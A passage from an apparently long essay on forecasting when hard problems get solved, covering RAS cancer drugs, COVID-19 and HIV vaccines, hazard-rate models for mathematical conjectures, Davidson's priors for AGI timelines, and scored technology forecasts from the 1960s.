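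The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such drug, sotorasib, for lung cancers with the G12C mutation in May 2021, 39 years after the mutated genes were discovered and eight years after the pocket was found. Its benefits were modest. Tumours shrank substantially in 37% of 124 patients, but in a later trial of 345 patients the drug didn't lengthen survival compared with chemotherapy, though some chemotherapy patients later switched to a drug of the same kind. OncoDaily's *Daraxonrasib Shows Antitumor Activity in Previously Treated RAS-Mutated Pancreatic Cancer* points out that the G12C mutation is rare in pancreatic cancer.

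Daraxonrasib works differently. It first binds to cyclophilin A, a common, normal protein inside the cell. The pair then binds to RAS in its "on" state, whether mutated or normal, and blocks its signal. Because the two proteins touch over a wide area, the drug doesn't need a deep pocket on RAS or have to displace GTP.

O’Reilly, Wainberg and Wolpin (2026), with colleagues, tested it in *Daraxonrasib or Chemotherapy in Previously Treated Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer*. They randomly assigned 500 patients whose cancer had spread and had got worse after earlier treatment:

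| | Daraxonrasib | Chemotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 248 | 252 |
| Median survival | 13.2 months | 6.7 months |
| Median time before the cancer grew or the patient died | 7.2 months | 3.6 months |
| Stopped because of side effects of treatment | 1.2% | 11.2% |

The hazard ratio for death was 0.40, so at any given time patients on daraxonrasib were dying at about 40% of the rate of those on chemotherapy. These figures come from the first planned analysis, after a median follow-up of 8.5 months, so the 13.2 months may change. Patients also knew which treatment they were given, and 38 of those assigned to chemotherapy never started it, compared with 7 in the other group. That could bias the comparison a little, but probably not enough to explain a gap this large. OncLive's *Daraxonrasib Improves OS Across Subgroups in Previously Treated mPDAC* (2026) covers an October subgroup analysis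 in which the overall hazard ratio was 0.42.

The FDA approved daraxonrasib on 26 August 2026, and Kret's *Daraxonrasib Gains EC Approval in Previously Treated Metastatic Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) reported European approval in November. Doctors are now trying it earlier in the disease. In a trial described in CURE's *Rasonque Plus Chemo Shows Lasting Responses in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026), 61 previously untreated patients received it with chemotherapy, and an estimated 76.6% were alive after a year. However, half of the patients who took daraxonrasib in the larger trial would be expected to die within about 13 months. Wahner reports that tumours become resistant, often by switching the RAS pathway back on. It was wrong to call RAS "undruggable", but nobody has cured metastatic pancreatic cancer with these drugs.

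It was also a good forecast for a long time. Suppose someone had predicted every year from 1982 to 2020 that no regulator would approve a drug that binds KRAS within the next ten years. They would have been right every year through 2010 and wrong every year after that, or right 29 times out of 39. The first wrong forecast, in 2011, came two years before Shokat's group reported the pocket, when hardly anyone could have known it was wrong.

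### What vaccine experts expected in 2020

In *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines*, Kane, Moyer and colleagues (2020) avoided the problem of selected cases by asking experts to predict dates before anyone knew the answer. They surveyed 28 vaccine specialists between 23 June and 5 July 2020. Twenty worked in universities, six in industry and two in government, and most were in Canada. The group's median experience with vaccines was 25 years.

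Each expert gave a best guess, a soonest date and a latest date for three milestones. McGill Reporter's *Expert opinion* lists the typical answers, shown here with the actual dates:

| Milestone | Soonest | Best guess | Latest | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Results from a trial of at least 5,000 people | December 2020 | March 2021 | July 2021 | 9 November 2020 |
| Vaccine for those at highest risk in the US or Canada | February 2021 | March or April 2021 | December 2021 | 14 December 2020 |
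| Vaccine for the general public in the US or Canada | June 2021 | September or October 2021 | July 2022 | April 2021 (US) |

Every milestone came before its typical "soonest" date. This counts as closer to one miss than three, because an early trial result made the later steps early too. The experts' median estimate was a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that its vaccine worked. Instead, Pfizer reported an efficacy of more than 90%. One success doesn't prove that 40% was too high, but worry about a failed trial probably pushed the experts' dates later.

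The experts did much better than someone who assumed that past conditions would continue. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* gives development times of 15 years for the rotavirus and human papillomavirus vaccines and 28 years for the influenza vaccine. The experts expected a vaccine for the public less than two years after the virus appeared, so they had allowed for most of the change in conditions. US officials, who talked about early 2021, came closer still. A larger survey in May 2020, *Expert Opinions on the Most Promising Treatments and Vaccine Candidates for COVID-19*, covered more than 1,000 virus researchers, most of whom correctly thought a vaccine was likely within 18 months.

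Expertise made little difference to the median date. In a follow-up, *Relationship between lay and expert perceptions of COVID-19 vaccine development timelines* (2022), Kimmelman's team reported when about 2,000 members of the public had expected a vaccine to be generally available. Their median best guesses were August 2021 in the US and September 2021 in Canada. These were slightly more accurate than the experts' guesses, though the public's individual answers varied much more.

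A simple calculation suggests why success of some kind was likely. At the time of the survey, three vaccines had reached the third and last phase of human trials, eight were in the second phase and 11 in the first. *Development of vaccines for SARS-CoV-2* gives typical failure rates of 30%, 69% and 42% for the three phases, and says that 15% of the products that pass all three never gain approval. A vaccine already in the third phase therefore had a chance of 0.58 × 0.85, or about 49%. The same method gives 15% for one in the second phase and 11% for one in the first. If the 22 vaccines were independent, the chance that all of them would fail was

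0.51³ × 0.85⁸ × 0.89¹¹ ≈ 1%

The vaccines' chances of success weren't independent, because most of them trained the immune system to attack the same "spike" protein on the virus. So 99% was too optimistic, but a forecaster who judged the goal by any single vaccine, which had roughly even odds at best, would have been much too pessimistic.

Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. It could do this because other researchers had already spent years learning how to get genetic instructions safely into cells and how to hold the spike protein of a related virus in the right shape. Testing ran from March to November. US regulators authorised Pfizer's vaccine about three weeks after the company applied, and another four months passed before every American adult could get a vaccine.

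The science alone probably does not explain why earlier vaccines took 15 or 28 years. In *Barriers Influencing Vaccine Development Timelines*, specialists ranked doubts about the return on investment highest among the things that slow ordinary vaccine development. In 2020 governments removed much of that barrier by paying for trials and factories before anyone knew which vaccines worked. Companies overlapped steps they would normally take one after another, and made millions of doses they would have had to throw away if the trials had failed.

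### The HIV vaccine and the HIV drugs

On 23 April 1984 Margaret Heckler, the US health secretary, announced that scientists had found the virus that causes AIDS. She said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. American researchers began testing a first candidate in 1987, only about a year later than she had hoped. People often wrongly retell her statement as a promise of a finished vaccine. But her listeners reasonably took it to mean that a working vaccine was not far off, and in 2026 there still isn't one.

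The hope for an HIV vaccine rested on a method that had worked before. In 1981 the FDA licensed a hepatitis B vaccine that contained only a protein from the virus's surface. Such a vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece of a virus, preparing it to mount the response by which most people recover from the infection. Once scientists had identified HIV, making a vaccine against it looked like similar work.

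People almost never recover from HIV infection, so vaccine designers had no successful immune response to copy. An untreated patient makes around ten billion virus particles a day, and HIV copies its genes with so many errors that almost every possible single-letter change probably arises somewhere in the body each day. Most of the virus's surface is covered in sugars that the immune system recognizes as the body's own. Within days of infection, HIV also inserts its genes into the DNA of long-lived cells, where antibodies can't reach them. Most vaccines can prevent illness even if a few cells become infected, but an HIV vaccine has to stop almost every infection at the start.

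The best result so far in an HIV vaccine trial came from Thailand in 2009. Among about 16,400 volunteers, 51 people given the vaccine became infected, compared with 74 given a placebo, a reduction of 31%. A modified version failed in South Africa, where researchers stopped a trial of 5,404 people in 2020 after 129 people given the vaccine and 123 given a placebo had become infected. Trials of a different vaccine design failed in 2021 and 2023.

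After years of infection, some patients make antibodies that block many strains at once. Researchers are trying to produce these antibodies with a series of different injections, the first of which must activate the rare immune cells that could develop into ones that make them. In a small trial reported in 2022, the first injection did this in 35 of 36 volunteers. That is encouraging, but no one has yet used the full series to produce protective antibodies in people. In 2025, the US National Institutes of Health decided not to renew funding for two leading research groups in the field.

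Drugs succeeded much sooner, because a drug only has to block something the virus needs and doesn't rely on the immune system. The FDA approved the first, AZT, in March 1987, less than three years after Heckler's announcement. A chemist had made it in 1964 as a possible cancer treatment. The virus soon became resistant to AZT alone, but in 1996 doctors began combining three drugs, so the virus needed several mutations at once to resist them. The AIDS death rate in the US fell by almost half the following year.

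Drugs have since come close to doing a vaccine's job. In a trial reported in 2024, none of the 2,134 young women in South Africa and Uganda who were given lenacapavir injections every six months caught HIV, compared with 55 of the 3,204 given daily pills. The FDA approved the injections for prevention in June 2025. Someone who correctly forecast that there would be no HIV vaccine by 2025 would have been wrong to conclude that no injection would reliably prevent HIV by then. A vaccine is still needed, because people have to keep coming back for the injections and somebody has to keep paying for them.

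### The war on cancer and Agar's horizon bias

In December 1969 campaigners took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. They asked why the country shouldn't try to do it by its 200th birthday, in 1976. They quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, who thought the country lacked only the will, the money and the kind of planning that had put a man on the Moon. Two years later Nixon signed the National Cancer Act, which expanded research but set no deadline for a cure.

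Some scientists objected at the time. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort on cancer to attempting a Moon landing without knowing Newton's laws of gravity. He had a good case, since researchers didn't find the mutated RAS genes in human tumours until 1982. The campaigners had assumed that the remaining work mostly required effort, as it largely had with Apollo.

The US cancer death rate, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991 and has since fallen by about a third, partly because fewer people smoke. About 70% of patients now survive at least five years after diagnosis, up from about half in the mid-1970s. Cancer still kills more than 600,000 Americans a year. Doctors can cure most cases of childhood leukaemia and testicular cancer, but they can rarely cure pancreatic cancer that has spread.

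The philosopher Nicholas Agar, in an essay for Project Syndicate, calls the mistake behind such hopes "horizon bias". People who can see or imagine a solution tend to think they will reach it soon. One of his examples is Farber's first leukaemia drugs in the 1940s, which produced remissions that didn't last. Another is Judah Folkman's discovery in the 1990s of drugs that cut off a tumour's blood supply in mice. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, reportedly said afterwards that Folkman would cure cancer in two years, though Watson disputed the quotation within days. Two decades later, Agar writes, the main result was an expensive drug that modestly extends some patients' lives.

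Agar explains the gap by evolution. Killing 99% of a tumour's cells differs from killing 99% of an army because the surviving cells are the ones that resist the treatment, and they multiply. A tumour one centimetre across has about a billion cells. If one cell in ten million resists a drug, the tumour contains about 100 resistant cells before treatment starts. If resistance to a second drug requires a separate mutation that is equally rare, only one such tumour in 100,000 would contain a cell that resists both.

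That is why doctors combine drugs, and it is roughly how they turned Farber's temporary remissions into cures. About 90% of children with the most common leukaemia now survive. Farber was right to hope for a cure for that disease, but it took decades longer than his early results suggested. In many other cancers, a single mutation can make the cancer resistant to both drugs, or patients can't tolerate high enough doses of the two together.

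Agar also argues that a disease which evades our immune system can probably evade our best immunotherapies too, since evolution finds better solutions than we can design. This is less convincing, because a tumour begins evolving from scratch in each patient and dies with that patient, so it doesn't inherit the defences that earlier tumours evolved. The argument fits HIV better, since the virus carries adaptations from one patient to the next. Immunotherapy also has lasting benefits for some people. In one trial of two such drugs for advanced melanoma, which used to kill most patients within a year, 43% were alive after ten years.

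Agar selected examples of failed optimism, just as Clarke selected examples of failed pessimism. Someone with horizon bias in 1945 would have expected too much of Farber's drugs, but would have been right to expect a great deal of penicillin. Still, Agar explains well why optimists go wrong. Experts tend to think a solution is near if they can see a route to it and far away if they can't, but they can't see the obstacles that nobody has met yet.

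### What separates the cases

A method that works on pain or stab wounds keeps working because they don't evolve, whereas HIV and tumours change under treatment, so treatments that work at first often stop working. The immune system can usually defeat the COVID-19 virus by itself, which showed that protection was possible before a vaccine existed, but researchers had hardly any such examples for HIV. One working drug was enough to refute "undruggable", while "a cure for cancer" requires success against hundreds of diseases. A forecaster could have noticed most of these differences in advance.

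These features are a rough guide at best, especially as they are easy to pick out afterwards. Hepatitis C mutates about as fast as HIV and has no vaccine either, yet since 2014 doctors have been able to cure more than 95% of patients with two or three months of pills. Unlike HIV, it doesn't insert its genes into the patient's DNA, and that turned out to matter more than how fast it mutates.

Testing is the part of the wait that new ideas shorten least. A vaccine trial has to wait until enough people catch the disease, and

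expected cases = people at risk × infection rate × time

Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial had about 43,500 participants and recorded its first 94 cases in less than four months because the disease was spreading fast. If the disease had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed about ten times as much time or as many people. The Thai HIV trial took six years from the first injections to the result. Researchers have finished only about ten large HIV vaccine trials in four decades, so they have had few chances to learn from failure.

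A better treatment can be tested in a shorter trial, because the number of deaths a cancer trial needs is roughly proportional to 1/(ln HR)², where HR is the hazard ratio it is designed to detect. O'Reilly and colleagues planned for 314 deaths among patients with the most common type of RAS mutation, assuming a hazard ratio of 0.70. About 48 would have been enough for a drug as effective as daraxonrasib turned out to be, but nobody could know that beforehand, and enrolling the patients still took almost 13 months.

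Regulators can save time too. The FDA approved daraxonrasib 6.5 months before the agency's deadline. Regulators can also accept an early sign of benefit, such as shrinking tumours, instead of waiting for survival data. That got sotorasib to patients sooner, but the later trial didn't show that patients lived longer on sotorasib than on chemotherapy.

In the earlier model with one missing tool, where the tool arrived at a rate of 10% a year, the chance of a solution was 76% within 20 years and 41% within ten. If a treatment then needs eight years of testing, the chance that patients can get it falls to 50% within 20 years and 4% within ten. Medical forecasts that assume present conditions will continue are therefore more reliable over short periods than similar forecasts in mathematics, where others can sometimes check a proof overnight.

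Even daraxonrasib, which had a large effect and a fast review, took about four years from its first patients in 2022 to approval. The COVID-19 vaccines took nine months from the first injection to authorisation, but they had almost unlimited money and the disease was everywhere. Without conditions like those, if nobody is running human trials of a new treatment for a disease, a forecaster can be fairly confident that no regulator will approve one within three years.

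## What the years a problem has stood open can tell

Unsolved problems in mathematics rarely offer signs that a solution is coming, as clinical trials do for new treatments, so people often go by how long a problem has been open. Some take a century of failure to mean that the problem is very hard, while others think a solution must be getting close. Either view can be reasonable, depending on how the hazard rate (the chance that a still-unsolved problem will be solved in the next year) changes over time.

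If a problem's hazard rate is constant, how long it has stood open doesn't help predict when it will be solved. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the next ten years is always 9.5%.

If new problems are a mixture of easy and hard ones that nobody can tell apart, then the longer a problem stays open, the more likely it is to be hard. Suppose half of all new conjectures have a 5% chance of being solved each year and the other half have a 0.5% chance. After 50 years mathematicians will have solved 92% of the easy ones but only 22% of the hard ones. More than nine in ten of those still open will then be hard, up from half at the start, even though no conjecture has become harder.

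The hazard rate can also rise as more people work on the problem with better tools. In the table below, it starts at 0.5% and grows by 2% a year.

| Chance of a solution in the next ten years | New problem | Open for 50 years | Open for 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate of 1% | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Mixture of easy and hard problems | 22% | 8% | 5% |
| Hazard rate rising by 2% a year | 5% | 14% | 34% |

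Historical data can't easily separate these cases, because the effects can cancel. If the easy problems get solved first while the number of mathematicians grows, the remaining problems might be solved at a steady rate for a century. That rate would change as soon as the number of mathematicians stopped growing or started growing much faster.

### Two attempts to date P versus NP

In December 2010 Samuel Arbesman and Rachel Courtland estimated in New Scientist that P versus NP had roughly a 50% chance of being settled by 2024. They based the estimate on how long 18 solved mathematical problems had taken. Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, recount the argument that followed. One reader objected that the method left out unsolved problems. Another critic pointed out that there were now more mathematicians, with better tools, so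 waiting times from past centuries might not apply to the next decade.

The first objection is serious because the bias can be large. When the number of conjectures is growing, most of them are young, and the only young ones on a list of solved problems are those that were solved quickly. If mathematicians pose 2% more conjectures each year and every open conjecture has a 1% chance of being solved each year, the solved ones will have taken 33 years on average, even though the true average wait is 100 years.

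Hisano and Sornette therefore included open problems. They started from Wikipedia's list of about 160 conjectures and found exact dates for 144. By January 2012, 60 of these had been solved and 84 were still open. The number of conjectures had grown by about 2% a year, close to the growth rate of the world's population. They simulated sets of conjectures that appeared at this growing rate and looked for the distribution of waiting times that best matched the real data. A constant chance of about 1% a year that an open conjecture would be solved, which implies an average wait of 100 years, fitted well.

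There is a quick way to check that rate. If the stock of open conjectures grows at a rate g, and mathematicians solve a share h of it each year, then in the long run

solved / open = h / g

Hisano and Sornette fitted their model after dropping problems with waits under 20 years, because their list seemed to be missing many of those. That left 42 solved and 80 open, so h is 0.02 × 42/80, or about 0.0105. Using all 144 conjectures would give 0.014. AI Impacts got about 0.006 from a similar list, so the rate is probably right to within a factor of two for conjectures famous enough to be on Wikipedia.

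It is much less clear whether the rate is constant. Hisano and Sornette found that three other distributions fitted about as well, and they preferred the constant rate for its simplicity. One alternative was a lognormal distribution with a median wait of 67 years, in which the hazard rate rises for about the first 24 years and then falls. So their data can't show whether a long record of failure should lower a forecaster's expectations. They also warned that the underlying rates changed over time, and that growth in the number of mathematicians "essentially hides the true distribution".

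In spite of this, they offered a best guess of 41% that someone would settle P versus NP by 2024. They describe the figure as combining the 1% rate with growth in the number of mathematicians, but it is exactly what the 1% rate gives with no growth at all, counted from 1971, when Stephen Cook posed the problem:

1 − e^(−0.01 × 53) = 1 − e^(−0.53) ≈ 41%

Someone in 1971 should have given a 41% chance. By 2012 the problem had stayed open for 41 of those 53 years, and with a constant hazard rate, the years already passed don't affect the chance of a later solution. Only 12 years remained, so the chance was 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%. Letting the hazard rate grow by 2% a year from 2012 raises this only to 13%. To get 41% in 12 years, the rate would have to be about 4.4% a year, more than four times the estimated 1%.

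Arbesman and Courtland gave P versus NP a 50% chance of being solved by 2024. A good reason to reject that figure is that they derived it only from solved problems. P versus NP was still open at the end of 2024, but that is hardly evidence against them, since events with a 50% chance fail to happen half the time.

Kang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time*, provide some evidence on whether the hazard rate was rising before AI. They collected 61 conjectures proved since 1960 and found no significant change in the time between conjecture and proof. If better tools had been making every conjecture much easier, that time should have fallen. But this list also contains only solved problems, and new tools can lengthen the average wait by bringing very old problems within reach. Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, had been open for more than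 350 years when Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s. The result is therefore weak evidence against a rising rate.

### The Riemann hypothesis as it looked in 2025

Bernhard Riemann posed his hypothesis about how the prime numbers are distributed in 1859, and by 2025 it had been open for 166 years. If the hazard rate were a constant 1% a year, the chance of a solution in the next ten years would be 9.5%.

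Someone who didn't trust that rate could have used Laplace's rule of succession, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that each year is a trial with the same chance of success, but that the chance is unknown and equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. After n failures, the chance that the next trial succeeds is 1/(n + 2). The chance of at least one success in the next m trials is

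m / (n + m + 1)

For n = 166 and m = 10 this is 10/177, or about 6%. Laplace's rule is a mixture model with every possible hazard rate instead of two, so the longer a problem has stood open, the lower its forecast chance of being solved in the next m years. The rule gives roughly even odds that a problem open for 166 years will stay open for another 166.

The answer changes again if a trial is a fixed amount of work instead of a year. If the number of people working on the hypothesis had grown by 2% a year since 1859 and kept growing at that rate, the ten years after 2025 would contain nearly a quarter as much work as the previous 166.

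| Assumption | Chance of a solution in 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate of 1% | 9.5% |
| Hisano and Sornette's lognormal distribution | 6% |
| Laplace's rule, counting years | 6% |
| Laplace's rule, counting work that grows by 2% a year | 19% |

All of these were defensible in 2025, and the AI-assisted proof of November 2026 doesn't refute any of them, because one early solution can't refute a probability. Showing that the rate was wrong would take many forecasts, or a reason to think conditions had changed.

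The obvious reason in this case is that the events of 2026 broke the table's assumption of stationarity, which Hisano and Sornette had already warned about. Every row assumes that the coming years would bring roughly the same amount of work as recent ones, or slightly more, and of a similar kind. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how OpenAI set 10,000 autonomous AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, and announced on 8 September that they had resolved the prize problem about them. The record from 1859 to 2025 included nothing like that.

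The dates alone provide some support for this. The Clay Mathematics Institute fixed its list of prize problems in 2000, so no problem was chosen because it had just been solved. Six were still unsolved at the start of 2026. If each independently had a 1% chance of being solved each year, the chance of two or more solutions in a given year would be about 1 in 700. People would have noticed such a coincidence in any year since 2000, so a fairer figure is the roughly 4% chance of it happening at least once in 26 years.

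Single successes are weaker evidence, because journalists write about old conjectures that somebody has just settled, and a few would be settled every year even at a steady rate. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* covers the Jacobian conjecture, and Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* covers the cycle double cover conjecture, a question about networks.

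### Counting effort instead of years

For many problems, nobody knows even roughly how much work a solution will take. Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) proposed a simple model for such problems in *Prioritising under uncertainty*, a lecture at Oxford, and in the essay *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. He assumes that each problem has a difficulty D and is solved once the total effort put into it reaches D. The forecaster doesn't know D even to the nearest power of ten. As a rough test of that much ignorance, he suggests that the probability of D falling between X and 10X should not exceed 30% for any X.

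A log-uniform prior is the assumption that D is equally likely to fall in each power of ten between a lower limit x and an upper limit y. The chance of a solution by the time total effort reaches z is then

log(z/x) / log(y/x)

If people have worked on a problem without success, and the remaining range for the total effort it needs covers k powers of ten, a tenfold rise in total effort has a 1 in k chance of solving it.

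| Powers of ten remaining | Total effort doubles | Total effort rises tenfold | Total effort rises a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 33% | 100% |
| 5 | 6% | 20% | 60% |
| 10 | 3% | 10% | 30% |

For example, if people have spent 1,000 years of work on a problem that might take up to 100 million, five powers of ten remain. Another 1,000 years would double the total, for a 6% chance of success. The 1,000 years after that would help less, because they would increase the total by only 50%.

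With this prior, the hazard rate depends on how fast total effort grows. If people do the same amount of work every year, the total grows by 1% a year after a century and by 0.5% after two, so the hazard rate falls over time, as in the mixture model. If the work done per year grows exponentially, the total eventually grows by a fixed percentage a year and the hazard rate is nearly constant. With three powers of ten remaining, growth of 7% a year gives a hazard rate of about 1%, because 0.07/ln(1,000) ≈ 0.01. If AI then raised total effort tenfold in one year, the chance of success in that year would be one in three. The number of years a problem has stood open is therefore a decent measure of effort only while effort grows smoothly.

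Choosing the upper limit is the hard part, and the choice matters a great deal. Laplace's rule has no upper limit. Applied to effort instead of years, it gives a 90% chance that a tenfold rise in the total will be enough, compared with 20% for a log-uniform prior with five powers of ten remaining. Both are supposed to express ignorance. Cotton-Barratt calls them broadly in line because in both the value of a little extra effort is inversely proportional to the effort already spent, but Laplace's rule gives a far more optimistic forecast. When a reader of his essay asked whether any set of solved problems had ever followed the Pareto distribution, of which Laplace's rule is a special case, Cotton-Barratt answered that he wasn't really defending it.

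He also describes cases where neither prior fits. If a project includes a predictable part that takes 1,000 units of work, it can't succeed with less work than that. If a known but slow method would take 100,000 units, the difficulty can't be higher than 100,000, and there is a good chance that it is exactly 100,000. If a goal may be impossible however much work people do, he would multiply the chance of success by the probability that the goal is possible. A forecaster who puts that probability at 80%, with five powers of ten remaining, should give a tenfold rise in work a 16% chance of success.

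The model also treats all effort as interchangeable. An hour of work by an AI agent may be worth much less than an hour by a specialist, or much more if the agent knows results from many fields. Without a way to convert agent hours into specialist hours, nobody can say whether 10,000 agents raised the total effort on a problem tenfold or barely at all.

A second essay by Cotton-Barratt extends the model to a field with many problems. In one example, the field has 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, and people work equally on all the unsolved ones. The first 200 units of work solve 16 problems (8 per 100 units), the next 800 solve 42 (about 5 per 100), and the next 1,000 solve 23 (about 2 per 100). A sudden increase in effort could therefore produce a burst of solutions followed by a slower period, so extrapolating from the first months after a new tool arrives would be risky.

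### Davidson's estimate for AGI

Davidson (2021) applied this kind of reasoning to AGI in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI became a research field. Each year this person hears how much work and computing power have gone into AI and whether AGI exists yet, but nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson asked what probability this person should give to AGI by 2036.

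After 64 years without AGI up to 2020, Laplace's rule gives about a 20% chance of achieving it in the following 16 years. Davidson rejects this because the same rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% in the first ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, since counting months instead of years raises the chance for the first ten years to 99%.

His solution is to choose a lower starting probability, which he calls the first-trial probability. If it is 1/N, then after n failures the chance of success in the next m trials is

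m / (N + n + m − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case N = 2. (Davidson also varies how strongly failures lower the estimate, but within the range he finds reasonable this matters less.)

To choose N, he looks at several classes of comparable projects. He considers ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build the most relevant. He lists 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years to complete, and then allows for the failures such a list leaves out. He considers mathematical conjectures the least relevant, and for these he takes a rate of about 1/170 a year from AI Impacts. He settles on a range of 1/1000 to 1/100 for 1/N, with a central value of 1/300, which implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of work. With N = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 16/379, or about 4%.

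The 64 years of failure have little effect on this result. Without them, the chance over 16 years would be 16/315, or about 5%. If a project probably needs centuries, six decades without success are roughly what one should expect. So someone who puts the chance of AGI by 2036 well below 4% can't justify it by those failures alone. They would need to have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries, or have other evidence.

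The definition of a trial matters more. Davidson also counted each 1% increase in the total years of work by AI researchers as a trial. He estimated that this total was growing by 11% a year, compared with 4.3% for American research in general. Each year of AI research then counts as about 2.5 ordinary years, which gives about 159 past failures instead of 64, but also about 40 future trials instead of 16. The resulting probability is 40/(300 + 159 + 40 − 1), or 8%.

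For computing power, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount anyone has used to develop an AI system. Davidson expected the price of computation to fall a hundredfold by 2036, and the cost of the largest training run to rise from about $4.6 million to somewhere between $100 million and $100 billion. If he starts counting in 1956, his main method gives a 7% chance for the lower spending figure and 13% for the higher one. His central estimate is 15%, mostly because he gives half the weight to calculations that start much later, when AI systems first used about as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. Earlier failures hardly count in those calculations, because nobody had enough computing power to make a real attempt.

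| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more total research work | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

Davidson combined the three definitions, gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, and estimated an 8% probability of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. His central estimate for 2100 is 20%. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a guide to his report, therefore lists the median as later than 2100.

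An obvious objection is that the calculation ignores how close AI systems are to AGI. Davidson left this out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust, and he agrees that for some readers it is the most important evidence. He also agrees that his figures for the first few years are too high. Assuming that AGI doesn't arrive by 2025 lowers his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. But the omission can also make the estimate too low, because the person in isolation learns each year only that AGI hasn't arrived, whether AI systems have stood still or can now do most of what AGI requires.

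Critics can also object that a constant chance per trial is unrealistic, since AGI probably requires several advances in sequence and nobody could have built it in 1957. Davidson tested models with multiple steps and found that after a few decades their estimates were within about a factor of two of his simple model's, because the models don't specify how many steps remain and there might be only one. The difference is much larger if a forecaster knows that several independent steps are missing. Under Laplace's rule, three missing steps lower the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 0.8%. Davidson's method excludes evidence about which steps are missing, and as with the ten steps to transformative AGI, it is hard to be sure that the steps are independent or even necessary.

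A commenter on a LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* argued that the idea of a "first trial" makes no sense for AGI, and called the method useless. The name is unfortunate, but the calculation doesn't require any single year to be a distinct attempt. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is equivalent to an even chance of success within 299 years of work at the usual pace, which is a meaningful judgement. A more serious problem is that this judgement largely determines the answer. Lowering the first-trial probability from 1/100 to 1/1,000 reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 1.5% when trials are years, and Davidson describes all his arguments for choosing a value as fairly weak.

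One might also worry that the method gives a respectable probability to anything people have tried to do for long enough, such as turning lead into gold by alchemy. Davidson replies that alchemy calls for different inputs: a much earlier start, a higher initial probability that the goal is impossible, and very few people now working on it. That seems right, but it means that a forecaster has to decide which goals are realistic before using the method.

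Counting effort instead of years also requires a forecast of future effort, and that forecast can be wrong if it assumes present conditions will continue. In Davidson's cautious case, the largest training run would cost $100 million by 2036. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that.

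## How technology forecasts have scored when checked

Several researchers have scored whole collections of forecasts, which avoids the selection bias in lists of famous mistakes. But most of these collections contain only forecasts that something *would* happen by a certain date, which correspond to the top row of the earlier table about rain. The scores therefore show how often optimistic forecasts were wrong, but very little about how often pessimistic ones were.

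### Two lists from the 1960s

In 1964 the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked 82 experts about the long-term future. Using RAND's new Delphi method, the experts answered a questionnaire separately, saw a summary of the group's answers and revised their own over several rounds. The panel's median date for controlled fusion power was in the mid-1980s, and the panel expected a permanent base on the Moon at about the same time.

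Nobody seems to have formally scored this study. *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (Bauman, 2020) reviews it informally for RAND. It counts artificial organs and automatic translation as hits, and control of gravity and of ageing as misses. It also counts oral contraception as a hit, although American doctors had been prescribing it since 1960, so a list like this can make the forecasters look more accurate than they were. The experts also expected the world's population to reach 8 billion in 2100, but it did so in 2022, so they didn't always overestimate the pace of change.

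Three years later the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts rate each one on a five-point scale, from 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true to 5 for a baffling one. About 45 of the 100 had an average rating of 2 or better, which he counted as accurate. The best-rated forecasts included business computers and satellite broadcasts to homes, and the worst included human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives. About 80% of the computer and communication forecasts were accurate, compared with less than about half in the other fields.

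Kahn and Wiener were probably far too confident. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, points out that they also listed 25 "less likely" innovations, with chances that work out at between 17% and 83%, so each of the main 100 should have had a chance above 83%. He admits that their wording is ambiguous, and that it is hard to say how good 45% is without other people's forecasts of the same innovations.

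Whenever the forecasters missed, they had predicted too much progress too soon, but the scoring method could not count a forecast as too pessimistic. An innovation that arrived in 1970 counts as a success on a list of developments expected by 2000, even if the forecaster privately expected it in 1995.

The economist John Kay argues that anyone in 1966 who projected the historic pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more progress than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics. This method is nearly the opposite of forecasting from present difficulty, which assumes that the tools will stay the same. It assumes instead that the rate of progress will stay the same, so it goes wrong when progress slows.

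### How much depends on the scoring rule

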